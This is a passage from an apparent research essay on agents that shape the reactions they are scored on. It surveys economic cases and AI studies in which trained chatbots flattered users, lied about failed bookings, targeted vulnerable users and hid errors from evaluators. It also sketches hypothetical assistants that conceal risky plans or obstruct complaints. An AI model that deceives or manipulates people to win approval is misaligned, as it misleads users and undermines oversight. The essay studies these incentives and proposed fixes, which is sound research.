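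Suppose the timber will be worth $100,000, the mulch $20,000, γ is 0.25 and δ is 0.8. The expected loss from waiting is 0.25 × 0.8 × ($100,000 − $20,000) = $16,000, so the owner gains by cutting early if doing so costs less than $16,000. This condition has the same form as the earlier rule for belief-shaping, in which the agent compares μ times the fall in the forecast with what it gives up.

Federal guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each woodpecker colony. Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony.

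Lueck and Michael studied 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina. Owners harvested 32% of them between 1984 and 1990. The woodpeckers can travel up to about 15 miles to find a new home, so the researchers counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They also accounted for the age, species and value of the trees. Owners with more colonies within 10 or 15 miles were more likely to harvest, and they cut their trees at a younger age. The number of colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect on whether owners harvested, possibly because some of those plots already had woodpeckers and their owners could not legally cut the trees.

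This works without changing anyone's beliefs. Even if the government knows exactly why an owner cut the trees, woodpeckers can't nest there once the trees are gone. The case is therefore an example of acting early, not of shaping beliefs. An AI agent could do the same. If the household assistant learns that from next month the owner must approve any transfer out of savings, it might move the money this month. A designer would still face this problem after removing every mental state from the penalty.

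An announcement alone can lead landowners to cut down trees. In 2006, the government told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that it was looking for woodpecker habitat to protect. According to *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, landowners responded by cutting down mature pines. An official who predicted the amount of habitat from owners' past logging would have overestimated it, as the Lucas critique would suggest.

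Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber, and more likely to clear whole areas when they did. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found this behavior among forestry companies but not among other private owners.

The main challenge to the 2003 result is Lueck and Michael's own follow-up (2004), which again found that owners cut trees younger in the 1980s where restrictions were more likely, but found little evidence of this in the 1990s. One possible reason is that the rules became less strict. In 1992, the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect. In 1995, it began offering owners who protected their existing woodpeckers a promise of no further restrictions. In the model, both changes reduce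 the gain from cutting early. However, the 1980s result could also partly reflect other differences between places with many woodpeckers and places with few.

### Cleaning up before the law requires it

A firm that expects a stricter law can also make the law less necessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this as a way to keep consumers out of politics. Consumers must spend time and money to campaign for a law, so if firms voluntarily give them enough of what they want, a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

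For example, suppose a proposed law would cut a factory's pollution by 100 tons, each ton is worth $100,000 to local residents, and a successful campaign for the law would cost them $4 million. If the factory does nothing, the residents campaign, because the law would bring them $10 million. If the factory voluntarily cuts 61 tons, the law would add only $3.9 million, so they don't campaign. They gain $6.1 million from the voluntary cut, compared with $6 million from the law after paying for the campaign. The factory also avoids the expense of cutting the last 39 tons.

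*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which voluntary action makes someone better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. But in this model the firm has no reason to do more than it must to prevent a campaign. If a campaign cost $8 million, the factory would have to cut only a little over 20 tons. Likewise, if an assistant's owner needs an hour to file a complaint, the assistant only has to behave well enough that complaining isn't worth the hour. The assistant would also gain by making complaints harder to file.

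To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when membership increased, so a threat can improve conduct.

The main challenge is that firms may reduce pollution for other reasons. Innes and Sam (2008) list several, such as avoiding lawsuits, preventing boycotts, and encouraging stricter standards that will hurt competitors more. A firm may also hope for fewer inspections. Thomas Lyon, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, so that reducing it also saves money. Some of these motives would also be stronger where more people belong to conservation groups, since boycotts, for instance, are probably a bigger danger there.

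### Comparing the responses

The four cases differ in who makes the forecast, what each response takes and how easily others can see it.

| Case | Who makes the forecast | What better conduct would take | What shaping takes | Can others see the shaping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings guidance | Analysts, who depend on managers for information | Higher profits within weeks | A few hints, and perhaps a lower share price for a while | Private hints are hard to see |
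| Donations | Regulators, who predict what a rule will do | Accepting the rule | A grant to a nonprofit | Tax records exist, but few people check them |
| Early logging | The landowner, who predicts whether birds will come | Giving up timber worth up to $200,000 per colony | Harvesting some years too soon | Yes, but it is legal |
| Voluntary clean-up | The firm, which predicts whether people will campaign | Cutting some pollution | Not studied | The firm wants people to notice the clean-up |

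How much money and effort each response takes seems to explain much of the difference. Managers can hardly raise a quarter's profits in its last few weeks, but they can talk to an analyst in an afternoon. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a polluter can avoid a law by doing only part of what it would demand, which makes better conduct cheaper. Bertrand and colleagues also found that donations were more strongly linked to joint comments when a rule attracted more attention, as one would expect if companies pay for support when more is at stake.

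This comparison is only suggestive, because none of these studies measured the cost of both responses for the same firm or landowner. A firm can also combine the two. A chemical company might reduce its emissions and fund a friendly nonprofit in the same year, and a researcher who looked only at emissions would count this as a success.

Visibility deters shaping only if somebody can act on it. Landowners cut their trees in plain sight because the law allowed it. Managers and donors have more reason to be discreet, since a hint or a comment loses its value if people know what is behind it. An executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote, in an email about groups that would defend its weedkiller, that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". Even so, managers might keep guiding forecasts after investors realized what they were doing, as in signal-jamming.

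Of the four cases, earnings guidance is most like a penalty on a predicted reaction, because the size of the penalty depends on someone else's forecast. The landowners and the polluters made their own predictions, so they had no forecaster to influence. But unlike the household assistant's predictor, an analyst can refuse to lower a forecast.

### What carries over to an AI agent

The basic comparison also applies to agents, because it depends only on the gains and losses from each response. An agent that maximizes its utility should make this comparison more consistently than a landowner, who may be fond of old trees or not know the law. Michael's forestry companies, which presumably treat timber as a business, are more like such an agent than the owners who didn't respond are.

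The methods used in these studies can also be applied to AI assistants. Richardson and colleagues looked for a change in forecasts just before insiders sold shares. A designer could similarly check whether an assistant's messages become more soothing shortly before it proposes a risky plan. Based on the Japanese study, the designer could also compare what the assistant tells its owner about a plan with what it predicts internally, if the designer can read its predictions.

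The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI assistants. Managers who mislead investors risk lawsuits and their reputations, and a nonprofit can lose members if they find out who paid for its opinions. GLAAD, a gay rights organization, endorsed a merger involving AT&T, and its president and six board members resigned after the press revealed that it had taken AT&T's money. No similar risks deter an assistant unless its designer includes them in its objective or people can switch it off. An assistant may also face less competition, since investors can compare several analysts but an owner may hear about the household's finances only from the assistant.

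An owner is harder to influence in one respect, because an owner gains nothing from false reassurance about the savings, while analysts gain something by going along with managers. But analysts are experts and most owners are not, so it is hard to guess which an assistant could persuade more easily.

In these four cases, researchers had to infer people's motives from how they responded to incentives that nobody had designed as a test. The researchers also didn't control when companies donated or where woodpeckers nested. By contrast, the designer of an AI agent writes the objective and can run the same agent in the same simulated household with and without the penalty.

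## Do trained AI systems shape the reactions they are scored on?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender with and without a penalty on predicted changes in its users' preferences. They simulated the users so that they could check the predictions against true preferences, which can't be observed directly in real people.

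### A penalty on changing tastes

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. The closer an item is to the user's preference, the more engagement it produces. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, usually one they like. The user's preference then drifts towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy, though users also give weight to what they enjoy now.

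Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave the recommender a reason to manipulate users. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so the recommender can please them more reliably. Users start near 130 degrees, away from the parts where they are easiest to please, so the recommender gets more engagement in the long run by moving them there.

The researchers trained a neural network to make the forecasts, using 7,500 records of past recommendations and picks, and checked it on another 2,500. Each record was ten steps long. The researchers specified how preferences lead to picks, but the network had to learn how preferences change. It could then simulate how an untried recommender would affect users.

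The penalty uses two baselines, which the researchers call safe shifts. One is the user's initial preference, and the other is the preference the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. At each step, the penalized recommender scores

x·p + x·p₀ + x·pᵣ

where x is the item the user picks, p is their current preference, p₀ is their initial one and pᵣ is the one they would have with random recommendations. Each product is the engagement the item would get from someone with that preference. The score equals 3x·p minus the two gaps (x·p − x·p₀) and (x·p − x·pᵣ). Dividing by 3 gives engagement minus a third of the total gap, so this is a penalty of the usual form with μ at 1/3.

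The table shows total scores over the ten steps for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted versions optimize only the next pick, while the long-term ones use reinforcement learning to maximize the total.

| Score | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
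| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-recommender preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender moved users far from where they started and gathered them in one region. The system therefore acted on an incentive that came from a reward. The short-sighted version had the same effect to a lesser degree, even though it did not plan ahead.

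With the penalty, the long-term recommender's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and its combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The rise mainly shows that training worked, because the penalized recommender learned to maximize the combined score. The users' actual preferences, which stayed closer to both baselines, are better evidence of the penalty's effect.

A real company would have to train on forecasts. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders this way, the penalized one still had a true combined score of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one, which manipulated users. The network estimated these scores at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score by more than a factor of two.

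### A pull towards old preferences

The recommender still has a control incentive, as in Carey's example of a penalized recommender. The recommender's selections influence the user's preferences and therefore what the user picks, and all three terms of the score depend on that pick. But the recommender now improves its score by keeping users close to the baselines.

Suppose a user initially gets 6 points of engagement from a gardening video and 2 from a political one. The forecaster predicts that with random recommendations these would become 5 and 3. Then a friend unexpectedly gets her interested in politics, and she now gets 6 from gardening and 8 from politics. The recommender's score adds her current, initial and predicted engagement with the video she picks, so it scores 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 if she picks politics and 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 if she picks gardening. The recommender gains by hiding political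 videos or by showing her videos that put her off politics. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to interfere in this way.

The results contain slight evidence of this pull. With the penalty, the items that users picked suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The gap meant to measure harm was negative, so the recommender received a bonus for serving old tastes. The scores don't show whether it also kept users' preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static", and combine several baselines partly for this reason.

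### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Most experiments on language models reward approval rather than penalize disapproval. When the feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down, the two objectives are nearly the same.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four kinds of conversation. The model is small by today's standards and had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained Llama to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

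| Conversation | What simulated users rate highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking succeeded, when the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Later replies, if they have tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
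| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and similar behavior appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The chatbot's false claims about bookings count as concealment because users couldn't see the error. In the advice conversations, the chatbot came closer to preparing someone's mind in advance, because it influenced what users did between its first reply and the rating. The researchers call that setup unrealistic because it assumes that users enjoy the harmful activity.

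A chatbot can learn to manipulate users even when few of them are easy to manipulate. In a version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A designer who looked at average behavior could easily miss this. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

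The researchers also tried to prevent the harm without changing the reward. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, because it still gained from any other way of avoiding their disappointment.

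These results show systems acting on an incentive, but the designers chose the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term preparation. When Williams and colleagues trained the model on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the model was not much more harmful than when trained on conversations of one or two steps.

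### Evaluators who see part of the work

Booking users gave bad feedback partly because they could not see what the chatbot had done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out in general what such feedback rewards. Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and let G_obs be the value the evaluator expects from what they saw. The evaluator's two possible errors are

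overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Standard training assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it teaches the agent to maximize G_obs. Suppose the resulting policy is not truly the best, the best policy does not maximize G_obs, and the evaluator's view contains no randomness. Then the trained policy must have at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. It may cause more overestimation to look better, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or it may reduce underestimation at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification.

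The proof uses the fact that, on average, a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. Suppose the best policy is worth 6 but appears to be worth 5, while the trained policy is worth 4 but appears to be worth 7. Apparent value minus true value is −1 for the best policy and 3 for the trained one, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

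In one example, an agent's task is to install graphics software, and the evaluator reads a log of its work. The agent can hide a failed attempt by suppressing error messages. This benefits the agent if the evaluator sees no message and assumes that the agent never attempted the installation, but not if the evaluator is suspicious enough when there is no message. In another example, the agent fills the log with details to prove that it succeeded, although the evaluator would prefer a short log.

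Lang and colleagues simulated both examples. In the first, the simulated agents switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the mathematics predicted. In the second, the results matched the predictions in all but four cases. The theorem shows what the best policy for this kind of training does, and the simulations show that simple agents find that policy, but neither shows how often a large model would find it.

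For a penalty on alarm, inflation could mean leaving bad news out of the monthly report, and overjustification could mean making the owner read forty pages of proof that nothing is wrong. If the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the average error would disappear, much as it did for a linear penalty and a Bayesian owner. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic. They also tried training that accounts for what the evaluator can see. This method found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, but it requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

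### Ratings before and after the consequences

If people misjudge an answer because they haven't yet seen its consequences, a designer could wait before asking for their feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given immediately after a conversation with feedback given in hindsight. In their main task, a shopping chatbot has a full table of product features that the customer can't see. For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution has to ask the chatbot which ones have it.

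The researchers measured the customer's true utility as −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would get 0.8.

Each chatbot learned from 10,000 comparisons judged by a larger language model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, a model simulated the customer's purchase and its outcome before the judge rated the conversation. The chatbot trained this way truthfully reported that no television on offer had 8K resolution.

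Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 real people, who shopped in ten scenarios with one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

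Participants could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned whether the product met their needs. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters and that people don't reliably notice the difference by themselves. But a language model supplied the training feedback, so the study doesn't show that training on real customers' ratings would have made the chatbot lie.

Hindsight helps because a false claim about a television can raise the customer's expectations without making the television any better. The simulated outcome doesn't include the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that even if the simulation has errors, the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. But it could steer customers towards products that the simulation overrates.

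Another gap is that participants in the study with real people learned nothing more about the products if they bought nothing. If training worked the same way, the chatbot would lose no points in hindsight for talking someone out of a suitable television. A household assistant penalized for its owner's alarm in hindsight could similarly avoid plans with visible risks and keep quiet about the opportunities its owner missed.

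Ratings from real chatbot users also suggest that hindsight has limits. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on such ratings could reward chatbots for having them. Approval was well below average when users' value judgments or actions seemed to have been distorted, but it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a distorted picture of reality, perhaps because they did not know it was distorted.

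### A live test on Meta's chatbot

Meta has trained a chatbot on predictions of users' reactions and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained Llama 3 on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, and compared three versions with at least a million prompts each.

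| Weight on predicted love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The rise in real reactions shows that the chatbot affected users as well as the predictor's scores. Its tone became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone isn't necessarily manipulative, and the test did not measure whether users' beliefs became less accurate. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

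The farewells look more like an exploited error. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over, even to a user who had only typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. An early goodbye probably doesn't make people happier, but it resembles messages that happy people had liked.

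The predictor also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract this, but safety still fell somewhat.

They also found that average predicted love correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on predicted love. They suggest using average predicted love, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. A company that did this would favor whatever behavior raises predicted love, even if it never trained a chatbot to raise it.

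### Sycophancy without a reward for approval

A model can learn to flatter by imitating text, so flattery alone doesn't show that a chatbot has an approval incentive. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and Zehr (2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training. They found that sycophancy is typically well established before training on human preferences begins, and concluded that such training is probably not the main cause.

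Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy, deferring to claims in the prompt and abandoning an answer when the user objects. They examined 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning an answer was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with further training.

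These findings are compatible, since some sycophancy seems to come from imitation and some from later training. But later training includes imitating example conversations as well as earning rewards, so sycophancy that appears during it doesn't necessarily come from the rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes a drift towards agreement to a gap in average reward, which would explain how approval training could strengthen existing sycophancy.

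Commercial chatbots also respond to users' emotions. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six of them the same facts about a premature decision, with or without signs of distress. By one judge's ratings, their average endorsement of the decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8 when the user showed distress, though Claude Opus showed no significant change. The comparison can't show whether an incentive to soothe people caused this behavior, because all the models had already finished training.

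### Rewards for a simulated user's mood

Researchers can test the incentive more directly by changing the users and keeping the training method the same. The method in *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), developed at Tencent, is suitable for this test. A language model plays a person with a problem and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. If distress is defined as 100 minus the score, this reward is equivalent to a penalty on final distress.

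Training on emotion scores from simulated users raised a small model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Wang and colleagues hoped that clearly derived emotion scores and varied users would limit reward hacking. But the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the higher score doesn't show whether the model learned to help people or to please the simulator.

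In this method, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they are blameless. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied that share from 0 to 50%. They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Half the posters were at fault. The researchers counted how often a chatbot told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

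The original model did this for 34% of the posters at fault. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34 to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the users raised it by about 3 or 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies. This is good evidence that the reward caused the change, because only the mixture of users differed.

The chatbot could have lost its ability to recognize fault, or it could have become readier to endorse everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with two standard measures. Let H be the share of blameless posters that the chatbot endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses. Then

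discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0. For the original model, H was 61% and F was 34%, so discrimination was about 0.69 and the criterion about 0.07. A lower criterion means that the chatbot endorses people more readily.

By one judge's ratings, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered the chatbot's criterion for endorsing a poster by 0.46 and raised its discrimination between blameless and at-fault posters by 0.12. Applied to the original model, these changes would mean endorsing about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of those at fault. The chatbot could tell the two groups apart at least as well as before, but it told more people in both groups that they had done nothing wrong.

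Asking for honesty hardly helped, since the chatbot's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't. Its training inputs usually didn't show which users wanted validation, so it learned one policy for everyone. When the researchers gave it each user's goal, it endorsed nearly all the validation-seekers, at fault or not, and became stricter with the others. Williams and colleagues had found the same kind of targeting when background details revealed which users were vulnerable.

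The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation. The language model that gave this rating didn't see the users' goals or emotion scores, but it probably picked up their wish for validation from their reactions. Among publicly released chatbots trained for empathy, five of the six that the researchers could use were more likely than their original models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. That comparison is weaker because the chatbots differ from their original models in several ways.

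Nobody has shown that real users would produce the same effect. Zhang and colleagues mainly used one small model and one simulator. They also measured what the chatbot said about fault, so they don't know whether its replies changed what anyone believed.

### Penalties on distress

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, come nearer to an explicit penalty on distress. In their simulated conversations, a language model plays a user and tracks negative emotion a and the quality of the relationship t, both from 0 to 100. During training, the chatbot's reward for each reply includes

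½ × (−Δa/100) + ½ × (Δt/100)

where Δ is the change since the previous reply. A reply that lowers negative emotion from 80 to 60 and raises the relationship from 20 to 30 earns 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. If another reply brings both back to where they were, it loses the same 0.15. Upsetting a user and then soothing them therefore earns no more in total than leaving them alone.

The chatbot also gets a reward for the user's final state, but this reward stops rising once the user reaches a realistic target. For instance, when the chatbot has to refuse a request, the target is a less frustrated user who may still dislike the refusal. This cap removes part of the incentive to soothe people completely, but the reward for each reply has no such target.

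Training raised a small model's test score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means no net progress. This shows that a chatbot can learn to reduce simulated distress. But the score depends on the simulated user's reaction, so it can't be used to tell honest comfort from flattery. In one type of scenario, the chatbot has made a mistake and the user is angry. If the user believed the chatbot's apology, the score would rise whether or not the chatbot had corrected anything.

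### Penalties on flattery and reliance

Other designers penalize the chatbot's words instead of the user's state. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting

λ × max(0, similarity − τ)

where similarity measures how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches the user's, and τ is a threshold below which the chatbot loses nothing. The suggested values are 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ, which the paper presents as a theoretical starting point. With these values, a similarity of 0.8 would lose the chatbot 0.05 points. Making the user feel better wouldn't reduce this penalty for the reply, but writing in a neutral tone would. A chatbot could still flatter someone in a neutral tone.

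*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as training goes on. A run on counseling conversations produced 13 penalties, including one for "unearned reassurance and praise", such as calling a member's idea clever when they had only restated it. That penalty targets soothing messages directly, but someone has to judge which reassurance is unearned.

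Zhang and colleagues got mixed results from penalties of this kind. They penalized a chatbot for endorsing users whose hidden goal was to reflect on or analyze their situation, and trained it three times from different random starting points. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In the third, it fell on conversations like those in training but rose by 9.5 points for new posters who had asked for honesty. A different penalty, which depended on whether the user was at fault, removed endorsement in one run, partly removed it in another and failed in the third. The researchers don't recommend either penalty as a fix.

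These failures show that adding a penalty to a reward for approval can have unpredictable effects, even when the penalty explicitly targets the unwanted behavior. They don't show that the chatbot was manipulating people to avoid a penalty, since the penalties applied to what it wrote, and changing a user's mind would not have reduced them directly.

Researchers have begun to build tests for emotional reliance on chatbots, but there seems to be no published experiment that trains a chatbot with a penalty on predicted reliance. *CoMPASS* (2026) scripts simulated users who gradually become dependent on a chatbot. Early on, users ask "What should I do?" instead of asking about options. Later they ask the chatbot to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and eventually they have trouble deciding anything without it. A designer could train a model to predict this progression and penalize a chatbot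 for the predicted reliance. The chatbot could then lower its penalty by encouraging users to consult friends or decide for themselves. But if the prediction depended on what users say, the chatbot could also lower its penalty by discouraging them from talking about how much they rely on it.

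## Can the incentive be removed while the penalty still works?

Chatbots trained on simulated users raised their scores by influencing those users, who gave the scores afterward. Several designs try to remove this incentive while keeping the penalty. They keep the causal path from the assistant's conduct to the penalty but cut the path that runs through the owner's mind, so that the assistant still loses points for bad conduct but gains nothing by changing the owner.

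### The fixed-person forecast

A fixed-person forecast predicts how the owner, as they were before the assistant acted, would react to a full description of what it did. In the savings example, a week of cheerful articles cut the forecast for the risky loans from 0.8 to 0.2. A fixed-person forecast would stay at 0.8, because it predicts the reaction of an owner who has been told about the articles but has not read them. The articles would still take 1 point off the task value.

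| Plan | Task value u | Fixed-person forecast R | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 10 | U at μ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe with reassurance | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Risky | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 2 | −14 |
| Risky with reassurance | 9 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 1 | −15 |

Reassurance now lowers the score of both plans at every μ. The safe plan without reassurance scores highest once μ exceeds about 5.7, just as it would if reassurance were impossible. Above μ = 60, doing nothing scores higher.

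The same change fixes the first insurance example, in which no μ made cancelling the streaming services the best plan. Leaving the insurance out of the monthly summary no longer lowers the forecast, because the owner in the forecast reads about it anyway. All three ways of dropping the insurance now have a forecast of 8, and cancelling the streaming services is the best plan for any μ between about 0.7 and 4.

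Honest and dishonest reassurance also get different scores. If a government guarantee covers the loans, the description includes it. The forecast for lending might then fall to 0.2, and at μ = 10 lending would score 8 without any articles. If there is no guarantee, lending scores 2, however optimistic the articles are. The owner in the forecast may also object to the articles. If reading about them raised the forecast from 0.8 to 0.9, the assistant would lose 2 points by sending them instead of 1.

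Everitt and colleagues proposed something similar for recommender systems. Their system earns points for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, not for real clicks. It still gains by offering posts the user would like, but not by changing what the user likes. To keep the model's predictions tied to the original user, they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post. A designer could likewise collect owners' reactions to single plans, each presented without any lead-up.

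The description is the weak point. If the assistant writes it, the assistant again has a reason to reassure the reader through selective disclosure. An automatic log of every transaction would be harder to slant, but the reader might miss the risky loan on line 4,000. The assistant also still gains by exploiting the forecaster's mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the words "fully diversified".

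### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out the general theory in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a robust part, which an agent may use freely, and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are delicate, since it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A share price is also delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

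Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action and Z the delicate state. The agent scores a by

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default action. Everything else takes the value it would have under a. In a causal diagram, this deletes every arrow that carries the agent's influence into Z. No path then runs from the action through Z to the utility, so the agent has no control incentive over Z.

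Z should be the owner's attitude to risk. The assistant then loses points for the alarm that its actual conduct would cause in an owner with the default attitude. If Z were the owner's alarm, every plan would lose the same number of points, as with a forecast made in advance.

The owner's knowledge is harder to classify as delicate or robust. If the designer treats it as delicate, the default owner has never heard of the loans and so isn't alarmed by them. If the designer treats it as robust, the agent benefits from concealing the loans. The fixed-person forecast avoids both problems by holding the owner's attitude fixed and assuming the owner knows everything.

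Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set Z_ā. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designer simulates how Z would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy. A state baseline uses a rule for how Z usually develops, and a fixed baseline leaves Z as it is. Whichever baseline is used must not depend on the action the agent picks, because that would bring the incentive back.

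### Barging and recommending

In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the game ends | Reward 1, and the game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the game ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

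An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. A path-specific agent with a fixed baseline scores each action as if the person stayed on the path. Barging doesn't raise that score, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that acted at random a tenth of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it then deliberately took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43. If each push had counted as a loss of 11, this version would have averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent −1.

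A household assistant that happened to calm its owner could exploit the calm in the same way if the designer used the owner's current attitude for each decision. Using the owner's attitude from the first day for every decision would prevent this.

The second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The recommenders learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. This selection favors recommenders that make their users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and used each of the three baselines to recalculate the selection scores.

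All three slowed the drift in preferences without affecting loyalty or meaningfully reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even under completely random recommendations, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations increased the drift by showing users the same topic more often.

### Frozen, counterfactual and decoupled objectives

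Several older designs turn out to be path-specific objectives with different delicate states and baselines.

| Design | Delicate state | What the agent's score uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences at the start |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function, which a user can update | The reward function that would exist if the agent had followed a safe policy |
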